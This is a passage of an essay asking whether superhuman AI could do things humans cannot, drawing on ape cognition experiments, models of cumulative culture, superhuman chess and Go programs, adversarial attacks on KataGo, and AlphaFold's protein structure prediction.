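It is also unclear how finely these tests can measure differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*. The monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of the apes, whose brains are much larger. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Either brain size matters little for these skills, or the tasks are too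 easy to reveal the advantages of a bigger brain. If the tasks are too easy, that would weaken the case against general intelligence, because a test that can't separate monkeys from apes might also miss a difference between apes and children.

The social scores may also underestimate the apes. In other experiments described in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees watched someone who wrongly believed that an object was still in its hiding place. The chimpanzees knew the object had gone, but they still looked towards that place in anticipation. This suggests they have some grasp of what others believe, even if they seldom show it when a human experimenter asks them to choose between containers.

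### A chimpanzee who seemed to have a better memory

In one well-known experiment, a chimpanzee appeared to do something that humans couldn't. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. In a harder version, five numerals appeared in random positions for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the right order from memory. A random guess had a 1 in 120 chance of being right.

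Inoue and Matsuzawa compared nine university students with the best of the young chimpanzees, Ayumu, and with his mother, Ai. The students and Ai became less accurate as the numerals were shown for less time. Ayumu did about equally well whether he saw the numerals for 650 milliseconds or for 210, which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen. At 210 milliseconds he got about 79% right, far more than any of the students.

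But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, whereas each student had a single session of 50 trials. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people practised and became as accurate as Ayumu. In a later experiment, two trained students did considerably better than Ayumu. Collins had written a blog post called "Chimps 1, Humans 0" after watching videos of Ayumu and failing badly at the task himself. He withdrew it in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*.

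Only four people were trained, but that is enough to show that humans can do the task. The humans in the first experiment had only lacked training, though its results alone would have suggested a qualitative gap. Apes, too, may only lack training for some of the things they seem unable to do. It is hard to extend this caution to rocketry, however, because nobody has any idea what training would teach a chimpanzee rocketry.

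### Puzzle boxes

No human could build a rocket alone from nothing either. Engineers start with metals, mathematics and fuels that other people developed over centuries. Psychologists call this process of building on earlier work "cumulative culture", and several have studied whether other animals are capable of it.

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, built a puzzle box with three stages, each of which depended on the one before. Pushing a door aside released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial released the best. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys got carrot, then apple, then grapes, while children aged three and four got stickers that were larger and more attractive at each stage.

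Four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, each had the box for 30 hours. One chimpanzee reached the third stage and four more reached the second. Dean and colleagues also trained a female from each of four other groups to do all three stages, but this didn't help the others in their groups much. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours. Of the 35 children, 15 reached it within two and a half hours.

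The children worked on the box together. They told each other what to do 23 times, for example "push that button there", and gave away 215 of their stickers. No chimpanzee or monkey gave away any food. Every child who reached the third stage had received instruction or a gift, or had mostly copied others, while seven of the eight children who achieved nothing had no such help. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture needs teaching, imitation and generosity, and that chimpanzees have too little of these.

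Nobody had tested whether a child could solve the box alone, an important gap in the experiment that Dean later helped to fill. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, some children reached the last stage without help. So an individual can work out the solution without culture, and the chimpanzees may have failed because they were worse at the puzzle itself. The primatologist Victoria Horner raised another doubt in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, wondering whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for sweets.

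A more recent experiment tested a skill that was certainly hard for chimpanzees to invent. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put a kind of vending machine into the enclosures of two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in a hole, and push the drawer back. About 75 balls lay near each machine. Each group was keen enough to break the lid off once, but in three months none of the 66 chimpanzees worked out how to operate the drawer.

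The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the next 39 two-hour sessions, 14 of the other chimpanzees learned the skill. A female called Rachel needed to see it done only nine times, while another, Maggie, watched 289 successful attempts and never managed it. The 14 who learned could not discover the skill on their own, but they could use it once another chimpanzee had shown them.

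Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found that bumblebees could learn from trained bees how to open a box that takes two steps to open. Humans are therefore not the only animals that can learn things from others that they could not have invented themselves.

### How small differences can compound

Many animals build on what earlier generations did. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argued from more than 30 years of fieldwork that chimpanzees' techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey probably accumulated in the same way. But *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that researchers have to infer that history because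 nobody saw it happen.

Chimpanzees have used tools for thousands, perhaps millions, of years, and they still crack nuts with stones. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, meaning that there seems to be no limit to the kinds of things it can come to include.

A simple calculation shows how a small difference in learning could produce this. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction f of the skills its parents had, and also invents n new ones. The number of skills, K, then changes as follows:

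$$K_{t+1} = fK_t + n$$

The number of skills in a group stops growing when the group forgets skills as fast as it invents them. If a group invents n skills per generation and keeps a fraction f of its existing skills, this happens at n/(1 − f) skills. With one invention per generation, a group that keeps 50% of its skills will level off at 2, a group that keeps 90% at 10, and a group that keeps 99% at 100.

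The ceiling can disappear if old skills help people to invent new ones, as knives help with making spears. Suppose each generation adds new skills equal to 8% of the existing number. If a group keeps 90% of its old skills each generation, its stock of skills will shrink by 2% per generation and never become large. If it keeps 94%, the stock will grow by 2% per generation, and after 500 generations, or about 12,500 years, it will be 20,000 times as large. Real cultures aren't this simple, but a difference of four percentage points, which might be hard to detect in a laboratory, could determine whether a species ever gets from cracking nuts to visiting the Moon.

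On this explanation, humans can do kinds of things that chimpanzees cannot, even though the difference in ability that caused this gap is modest. It also means that much of the gap is between human civilisation and chimpanzees, rather than between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain.

### A difference in kind

Other psychologists doubt that better social learning is enough. Darwin thought the mental difference between humans and other animals was one "of degree and not of kind". *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that he was wrong. Many animals can learn to choose the larger of two objects, which means noticing a relation between them. Seeing that a glove is to a hand as a sock is to a foot requires noticing that two relations are the same, although the objects are different. Penn and colleagues claim that humans are far better than any other animal at this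 higher-order reasoning.

They describe the ability using the computer scientist Allen Newell's idea of a physical symbol system, which stores symbols and combines them by rules, so that the meaning of a combination depends on how its parts are arranged. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. A mind that can do this with any symbols can form an unlimited number of new thoughts, which might explain why human culture is open-ended.

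Bownds (2008) reports in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* that most of the researchers who commented on Penn and colleagues' paper opposed it vigorously, and that several cited evidence that dolphins and birds can reason flexibly about relations. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might do better if they had the early experiences that lead to such reasoning in children, although nobody yet knows which experiences those are. The results from the students compared with Ayumu suggest that experience could matter. Penn and colleagues defended the uniqueness of the human mind in a reply, *Darwin's triumph*.

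Suddendorf (2008) objected that the gap looks sharp only because the species closest to us have all died out. If Neanderthals and earlier human relatives were still alive, we might see a series of small steps from ape to human. He also thought it premature to attribute the whole gap to one trait. His first point concerns how the gap arose and doesn't make it narrower today. Chimpanzees can't build rockets, even if some extinct species had abilities between theirs and ours. Similarly, a superintelligence could develop through many small improvements and still be able to do things that humans can't.

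### The case for a further step

Whatever the explanation, chimpanzees and humans show that two closely related species, with brains made of the same kinds of cells, can differ in what they are able to do at all. The change that separated them was small in biological terms. It took about six million years and roughly tripled the size of the brain, and its effects are still growing.

It would also be a strange coincidence if humans had reached the highest possible level. In a LessWrong forum discussion with DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer who doubts that there is a further step, one participant argued that humans are probably about as stupid as a species can be and still build a civilisation, because any less capable ancestor that could have built one would have done so first. He compared humans to the first amphibian to crawl onto a beach, which was much worse at living on land than its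 descendants. Brains also use a great deal of energy, so evolution could have stopped enlarging them even if larger ones would have been more capable. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and an AI in a data centre can use far more.

This makes it likely that minds better than ours are possible, but it does not show that they could do new things, because a better mind might only be a faster one. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tried to rule this out by imagining a sped-up dog, like the one in the *FAQ* on superintelligence. He asked whether the dog would reach a human insight even after a thousand years. He evidently thought it would not, although he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog might. The superhuman minds he considered most significant would also be more than fast human minds.

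The puzzle-box experiments provide some evidence for Vinge's view. Dean's chimpanzees had twelve times as long as the children and still did much worse, and the chimpanzees in Zambia made no progress with the drawer in three months. But the dog in Vinge's example lacks both a human brain and human teachers, so the example can't separate their effects. A person who spent a thousand years alone from birth might not come up with many human insights either. Still, a lack of teachers can't be the whole explanation, because pet dogs live among people who would gladly teach them, and none has learned algebra.

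### Is there a ladder to climb?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks it is a mistake to rank chimpanzees, humans and superintelligences from lowest to highest. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he argues that intelligence consists of many different abilities and that no single scale covers them all. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human can do. Kelly concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless and that future AIs will be different from us but not above us.

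The experiments support his premise. Chimpanzees did much better than toddlers at using the stick, but much worse at solving a problem after watching a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues also mention that pet dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Any ranking of the three species would depend on how much each task counts.

But a qualitative gap requires only one task that one side can do and the other cannot. Kelly also does not discuss how much better humans are than other animals at making up for their disadvantages. Humans can mark the position of every acorn on a map, and students can practise until they match Ayumu, but squirrels and chimpanzees have no comparable way to make up for their inability to do physics. If humans were similarly unable to make up for their disadvantages relative to a superintelligence, it would matter little whether the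 two could be ranked on a single scale.

Kelly expects something like this. He writes that we will build new kinds of minds to solve problems that "our intelligence alone cannot", and he suggests that some hard problems in science will require us first to invent a new way of thinking and then to combine it with our own. Under the rule that humans may not hand the task to an AI, those are tasks that AI can do and humans can't. He disagrees with people who predict superintelligence partly about what to call it.

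He also argues that no one system could be best at everything, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another. That may be true of a single mind of fixed size, but a large system could avoid this trade-off by containing many specialists, as a university does.

### One threshold, or more than one

DragonGod gives a different reason for thinking that a superintelligence will not surpass humans the way humans surpass chimpanzees. On this view, which resembles Deutsch's, language and abstract reasoning let humans learn about anything. Once a mind crosses that threshold, there is "nowhere higher to jump to". A better language might be more convenient than English, but it could not express anything that is impossible to express in English.

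The calculation about compounding skills seems to support this. The important step is from a culture whose skills level off to one whose skills keep growing, and a species can take that step only once. After that, better learning only speeds up the growth. Skills that grow by 2% per generation take about 35 generations to double, while skills that grow by 20% take about four. If faster growth is all that separates a superintelligence from us, it would differ from us only in efficiency.

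However, something can grow forever without including everything. Someone who counts 2, 4, 6 and so on will never run out of numbers and never reach 7. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion made a similar point about language. Some ways of writing numbers can express any whole number, however large, but not a half. People extended their notation when they thought of fractions, and they can extend their languages when a thought doesn't fit, but only if they are able to have that thought.

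The explanation in terms of symbols also allows for minds more capable than ours. Penn and colleagues claim only that humans come closer than other animals to a true physical symbol system. People lose track of sentences with too many nested clauses, and they struggle with analogies that involve many relations at once. A machine could come closer still. This might let it solve problems that humans cannot solve even with paper, or only let it solve the same problems without paper. The argument about running a program by hand left the same question unanswered.

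One participant asked DragonGod which part of the argument a chimpanzee could not have made when comparing itself with an ant, shortly before humans took over the world. The chimpanzee might have noted that chimpanzees can use tools, form alliances and learn from each other, and that ants can do little of this. It might have concluded that chimpanzees had crossed the decisive threshold, and that any cleverer animal would only fish for termites faster. DragonGod called this a powerful intuition pump but was not persuaded.

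The obvious reply is that a chimpanzee could not have made any argument at all, which is what being below the threshold means. Humans can describe many things they can't yet do, such as stopping people from ageing, and this gives some reason to think that our position is not like the chimpanzee's. But being able to describe a goal is not enough to reach it, just as knowing that they wanted the peanuts was not enough for the chimpanzees in Zambia to get them.

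Another participant proposed a thought experiment to test whether time is all that humans lack. A powerful being puts you in a simulated world with endless resources, eternal youth and a copy of everything humanity knows. You may bring in other people, but nobody cleverer than you. There is a way out, which a superintelligence would find quickly, and you may take as long as you like. If you can imagine never finding it, you do not believe that enough time would let people solve anything. The example can't show who is right, because it assumes that there is a way out which some minds would find obvious and others might miss. But it does make clear that DragonGod has to deny that people with unlimited time could fail to find it.

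Supporters of a further step have trouble naming a useful task that humans could never do. The history of our own species suggests that this is weak evidence that no such task exists, though DragonGod does count it as evidence. Another participant asked what in early human language would have let an observer predict that it would lead to anything so different from what apes do. Someone who watched small bands of humans and chimpanzees 100,000 years ago would have seen that the humans made better tools and talked more. Neither the observer nor the humans would have had much reason to predict rockets.

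## Chess and Go

Chess and Go programs already play better than any human, so we can observe superhuman play instead of having to predict it. IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. Programs took longer to beat the best Go players because Go has far more possible moves. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Current programs are much stronger than Deep Blue and AlphaGo were.

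A program that only plays a board game is a long way from superintelligence. But chess and Go players have tried for years to make up for having weaker judgement than the programs, by thinking for longer, playing as a team and learning from the programs, and they have kept good records of the results.

### What a rating difference means

Chess players measure strength with the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game is:

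$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each expect half a point. If A's rating is 800 points below B's, the exponent is 2, so A expects 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.01 points. In a hundred games A would score about one point, which could mean one win and 99 losses, or two draws and 98 losses.

The best human chess players have ratings a little above 2800, while the program Stockfish 18 is rated above 3800 on one list from March 2026. These ratings can't be meaningfully subtracted, because the programs earned theirs by playing each other. The rating formula uses only differences, so adding 500 points to every program on the list would not change any of the predictions for games between them.

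Even ratings based on games against humans depend heavily on the scale. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) rates one program on four scales after the same series of fast games. (Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a free program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero.) The program is rated 2582 on the international chess federation's scale for fast games, 2614 on its scale for long games, 2860 on the website Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. Nobody knows exactly how far the best programs are ahead of the best humans, so the 800 points are only an example.

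### How much thinking time is worth

Suppose a player gained 50 rating points every time their thinking time doubled. To make up 800 points, they would need 16 doublings, or 65,536 times as much time. Players get about two hours each in a long tournament game, so this player would need about 15 years of continuous thinking for one game.

The 50 points are also only illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. In tests of Stockfish 8, from 2016, doubling the computing power added roughly 30 points when the program already had plenty. When a program has very little, a doubling can add as much as 300. On the list from March 2026, Stockfish 18 gained only 10 points when it ran on four processor cores instead of two. Programs this strong draw about nine in ten games against each other, which leaves few losses that extra computation could prevent.

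People seem to gain much more from extra time. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps to run Leela's games against humans, compares games at two speeds. People had 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move in the fast games, and 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move in the slow ones. Leela moved quickly in both, so the extra time helped only the humans. Kaufman puts the improvement at about 600 Elo points and says the usual estimate is around 500. Over 60 moves, the humans had 5 minutes in the fast games and 120 in the slow ones, which is 24 times as much, or about 4.6 doublings. By these estimates, each doubling was worth between 110 and 130 points.

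The table shows how long a player would need to make up 800 points at each of these rates.

| Gain per doubling | Doublings needed | Time multiplied by | Two hours become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 points | 7.3 | 150 | 13 days |
| 50 points | 16 | 65,536 | 15 years |
| 30 points | 26.7 | 107 million | 24,000 years |
| 10 points | 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^20 years |

The top row is probably too optimistic. Kaufman's figure covers the range between five minutes and two hours, where extra time lets a player calculate moves they would otherwise have to guess. A second week of studying a position is unlikely to add another 110 points. If human gains fall as steeply as Stockfish's do, the real answer is further down the table. Nobody has measured this. Correspondence chess players take days over each move, but they generally have programs to help them.

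A person with enough time and paper could in principle work out the best move in every chess or Go position, because both games have a finite number of positions. Chess has about 10^44. If eight billion people each examined one position per second, they would need about 4 × 10^26 years. Even then, they might not be able to force a win, because most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

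### Starting without a queen

Grandmasters rarely play the best programs on equal terms any more, because they would almost always lose. Instead they play at odds, with the program starting without one of its pieces. Between strong humans, an extra knight at the start is normally decisive. When Leela, one of these programs, starts without a knight, everyone involved agrees that its position is lost, and the human only has to convert the advantage into a win.

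According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the Czech grandmaster David Navara convincingly beat Leela in March 2024 when it started without a piece. The developers then trained a separate neural network for such games. In December, the new version won its match against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an even more lopsided result in an unofficial match with Aleksandr Lenderman. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost 14–2 at knight odds, meaning that Leela started without a knight. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura then also lost at rook odds and was surprised by the score. In the table, "3+2" means 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move.

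| Human side | Leela starts without | Time | Human wins | Draws | Human losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, March 2024 | a knight | fast, mostly 3+2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Lenderman, 2024 | a knight | 15+10 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Liang, December 2024 | a knight | fast, mostly 3+2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | a rook | 3+2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Players in the world top 50, 2025 | a rook | mostly 3+2 | 9 | 11 | 39 |
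| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | a rook | 90+30 | 5 | 8 | 18 |

The players in Jerusalem were much weaker than the others, rated between 1900 and 2463, and they had far more time. Kaufman estimates from their results that an international master rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds in a long game. In fast games, players rated over 2700 lose heavily at the same odds.

Liang's results show how more time helped a single player. He lost six of his ten games at 3+2 and drew the other four, but in the four slower games he had one win and three draws. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, had 60 minutes plus 30 seconds per move for his match at knight odds in January 2025. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes updates from Kaufman that had Benjamin leading 4–3 with one game to play. But time wasn't the only factor, since Lenderman did badly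 with fairly generous time.

In the most extreme experiment, in March 2026, Leela gave up its queen in return for one of the human's knights. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to outscore it over 30 games. Several grandmasters tried and failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose fast-chess rating is over 2700, lost on his first day but eventually won 20–14 at three minutes plus one second per move. The only other player who came close was an international master who scored 25–32.

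The players who lost all knew that a queen is worth more than a knight. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that the program steered toward blocked positions in which people could not see how to win without giving back some of their advantage, and that beating it took more than 70 moves on average. In Jerusalem, nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 92%. The losers knew what to do in general and could have found most of the individual moves, but they didn't find enough of them in a row.

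### Kasparov against the World

If one person can't think for 15 years, perhaps thousands of people could think for a few days each. In 1999, Kasparov played a game over the internet against anybody who wanted to take part. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted on Black's moves, and the move with the most votes was played. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but he wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

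Hardly any of the voters could have given him a difficult game alone, so the crowd was clearly much stronger than its typical member. The World did well largely because it had a way of finding its best analysts and mostly followed their advice, not just because it voted. A few young masters published recommendations before each vote, and participants compared analysis on an online forum. One of the masters, 15-year-old Irina Krush, suggested a new move in the opening that made the game unusually complicated.

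Voting alone is not enough, because adding voters magnifies whatever tendency they already have. If each of 1,001 voters independently has a 55% chance of picking the better of two moves, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If that chance is only 45%, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time. The positions that decide games between strong players are often those in which the natural move is a mistake.

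In Go, the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol astonished the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. If that is right, the move would have received about five votes from a crowd of 50,000. The crowd would have played it only if those five people could persuade the others, for instance by showing them how the game would continue. A large group can make up for weaker judgement when at least one member finds the right idea and the others can recognise it. Bostrom's collective superintelligence would presumably have better ways of sharing and recognising such ideas than an internet forum.

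The World lost the match, which was a single game against a human opponent. Kasparov was rated far above the voters but only a few hundred points above the masters who advised them. Nobody has organised a crowd to play a modern engine without help from chess programs.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also try to learn the better player's judgement. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so some of what it learned may be new to humans. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such ideas and teach them to four of the world's best players, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024.

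AlphaZero combines a neural network, which estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, with a search through possible continuations. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the position.

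To find a concept, they compare the continuation that AlphaZero chose with one that it rejected, and look for a v that scores at least as high after every move of the chosen one:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Here z⁺ is the position after t moves of the chosen continuation, z⁻ is the position after t moves of the rejected one, and T is the number of moves compared. The expression on the left is the total size of the numbers in v. Making it small forces most of them to be zero, which keeps the concept simple. A v of all zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice the chosen continuation has to score higher than the rejected one by some margin. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

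This produces many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then trained an earlier, weaker version on examples of each concept and tested it on new positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To check whether the remaining concepts were new, they tried to reconstruct each one from the patterns the network forms when it processes human games, and then from those it forms when it processes AlphaZero's own games. They dropped another 27.1% because the patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently give the better reconstruction.

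In one example, White's queen and rooks stand ready to attack the black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep an advantage.

Each grandmaster solved 12 or 16 puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried the same number of new puzzles on the same concepts. The share of moves that matched AlphaZero's rose from 0% to 42% for one grandmaster, 33% to 58% for another, 25% to 42% for a third, and 38% to 44% for the fourth. Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

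All four grandmasters improved, but 52 puzzles are not many, and no comparison group solved the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The grandmasters may partly have learned to expect surprising answers. They also had trouble with some concepts. For one that involved giving up a pawn to gain space, a grandmaster found the right move before the lesson but chose a different one in a similar position afterwards. Others mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but decided against it. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says more cautiously that the results "suggest" an improvement.

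Still, humans seem able to learn some of the concepts that AlphaZero uses and they don't. It is harder to tell how many, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that another program had learned from a few examples. Many of the discarded candidates probably applied to just one position, but others may have been sound ideas that are hard to teach. Schut and colleagues also point out that AlphaZero can choose complicated positions because it calculates so much, and teaching can't give a person that ability.

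### How Go players changed

Go players have been learning from programs on a much larger scale. After losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him and reports that AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without any human games, beat that version 89–11 a few months later. That score implies a gap of about 360 Elo points, so even the program that beat Ke Jie was far from perfect.

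In the same year, programs of similar design became freely available. Researchers can measure the quality of a human move by having such a program estimate how much the move reduces the player's chance of winning. *Computers and chess masters* describes three studies of this kind. Choi and colleagues found that move quality was fairly stable until early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two percentage points above the old level in less than two years. Younger players improved more than older ones.

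Shin and colleagues found a natural experiment that makes it unlikely the timing was a coincidence. Go players serving in the South Korean army had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did. In another study, Shin and colleagues found that human moves also became more novel, and that more novel play was associated with better play. If players had only memorised the programs' usual moves, one might expect their play to have become more alike.

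But some of the change probably is imitation. When researchers replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, its moves matched the human moves more and more often, and the match rate rose steeply after 2017. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied the openings of more than 118,000 games played between 1600 and 2024 and found that AI had only a modest, short-lived effect on their variety. The surge of new openings in the early 20th century had nothing to do with computers. Human players seem to have been closer to the programs than Ke Jie feared, at least in the opening.

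So teaching works for ordinary professionals as well as world champions. But the improvement levelled off within two years, and professionals who play normally still lose to the programs.

### A trick that beats the programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games by playing abnormally, although it does not play Go well. In the best-known version of the attack, the program lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones and gradually surrounds it. KataGo plays as though the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, a mistake that a decent amateur would be unlikely to make.

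The same trick worked against other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts can also learn it and then consistently beat the programs without a computer's help. Before 2022, people would have said that no human could do this. Humans apparently already had the ability but were missing an idea, which came from another program.

The weakness has been hard to repair. Wang and colleagues report that it remained in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. Tom Tseng and several of his co-authors later tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-constructed positions, training it against a series of new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

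In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses from ours because they work differently inside. We should therefore expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look easy to us. They compare these failures to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone. People tend to treat an AI system's failures as evidence that it never understood anything, but nobody regards optical illusions as evidence that humans lack intelligence. By the same reasoning, an outstanding result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that a system is good at others.

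They go further and predict that humans will probably keep some advantages for as long as our minds and AI systems differ in design. They consider this mixture much more likely than a superintelligence that surpasses us at nearly everything. The Go attacks support the first part of their argument well, since KataGo has a serious blind spot in the only game it plays. The prediction is less secure, because a blind spot helps only people who know about it, and Wang and colleagues had to train a program against KataGo to find this one. The blind spot also persisted because KataGo cannot work out why it keeps losing and correct itself. A more general system might be able to, although the failed repairs suggest that this can be difficult even when everyone knows what the problem is.

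### One move and a whole match

In choosing a single move, programs are usually only more efficient than humans. Given hours instead of seconds, a grandmaster will find many of the moves that a program finds at once. Grandmasters can find others after being taught the ideas behind them, as with some of AlphaZero's ideas. There may be a few moves that no human would find in a reasonable time, but people can often work out why they are good once a program has played them.

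A small difference in how reliably players avoid serious mistakes can decide nearly every game in a match, even if it would be hard to notice on any one move. If a game lasts 60 moves and one serious mistake is enough to lose it, a player who avoids serious mistakes on 95% of moves will get through the game without one about 5% of the time. At 99% per move, this rises to 55%, and a program that manages 99.9% will succeed 94% of the time.

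Under tournament rules and without help from other programs, humans cannot win a match against the best chess programs, so the gap is qualitative. It becomes an efficiency gap only if there is no limit on time. Nobody knows whether a grandmaster with several weeks for each move could hold a modern program to a series of draws. In Go, by contrast, someone who has learned the right trick can already beat some of the strongest programs at normal speed.

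More time would help a human player only if the rules made the program wait, because the program can also use any extra time it gets.

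## Predicting the shapes of proteins

Working out a protein's shape involves no opponent, so people can take as long as they like. Biologists have done it in laboratories since the 1950s, usually one protein at a time. By 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold could predict most of these shapes in minutes or hours.

Whether AlphaFold does something humans cannot do depends on how we describe the task. People could already find a protein's shape, though slowly and at great cost. But nobody could work it out from the protein's chemical formula just by thinking.

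### How laboratories find a shape

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, often a few hundred. There are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters, called its sequence. They can read this sequence from an organism's DNA. In the cell, the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Many drugs, for example, work by fitting into a pocket in a protein and blocking it. The sequence doesn't show where the pockets are, because amino acids that are far apart on the chain may end up side by side when it folds.

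X-ray crystallography is the older of the two main laboratory methods. Researchers have to purify the protein and find conditions in which it forms crystals, as The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains. They then shine X-rays through a crystal, use the resulting pattern of spots to calculate a map of where the electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms to the map. In the other method, cryo-electron microscopy, researchers freeze the protein in a thin layer of ice instead of crystallizing it, then combine images of many thousands of copies seen from different angles.

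Scientists deposit the structures they determine in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. According to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*, 53% of the structures they deposited in 2025 came from X-ray crystallography and 45% from electron microscopy. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, write that a single structure takes months to years of work. *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month* estimates that replacing the archive's 230,000 or so structures would cost more than $23 billion, or about $100,000 each.

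### From a string of letters to a shape

In principle, a computer could simulate the forces between the atoms as the chain folds, but this takes too much computation even for medium-sized proteins. Trying every shape would also be hopeless, because even if each of 100 links could take only three positions, there would be about 5 × 10^47 shapes.

AlphaFold uses evidence from evolution instead. It searches databases of billions of sequences for related proteins in other organisms, and lines them up so that matching positions are in the same column. Suppose the 20th and 75th amino acids touch in the folded protein. If a mutation replaces one with a larger amino acid, the protein may keep working only if the other is replaced with a smaller one. Two positions that have tended to change together are therefore probably close together in the folded protein.

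A neural network uses these clues to fill in a table that represents how each pair of amino acids is related in space. The entries have to be consistent. If amino acid A is 5 units from B, and B is 5 units from C, then A can't be more than 10 units from C. The network therefore updates the entries in groups of three. It also uses the table to reinterpret the related sequences, and repeats this exchange 48 times.

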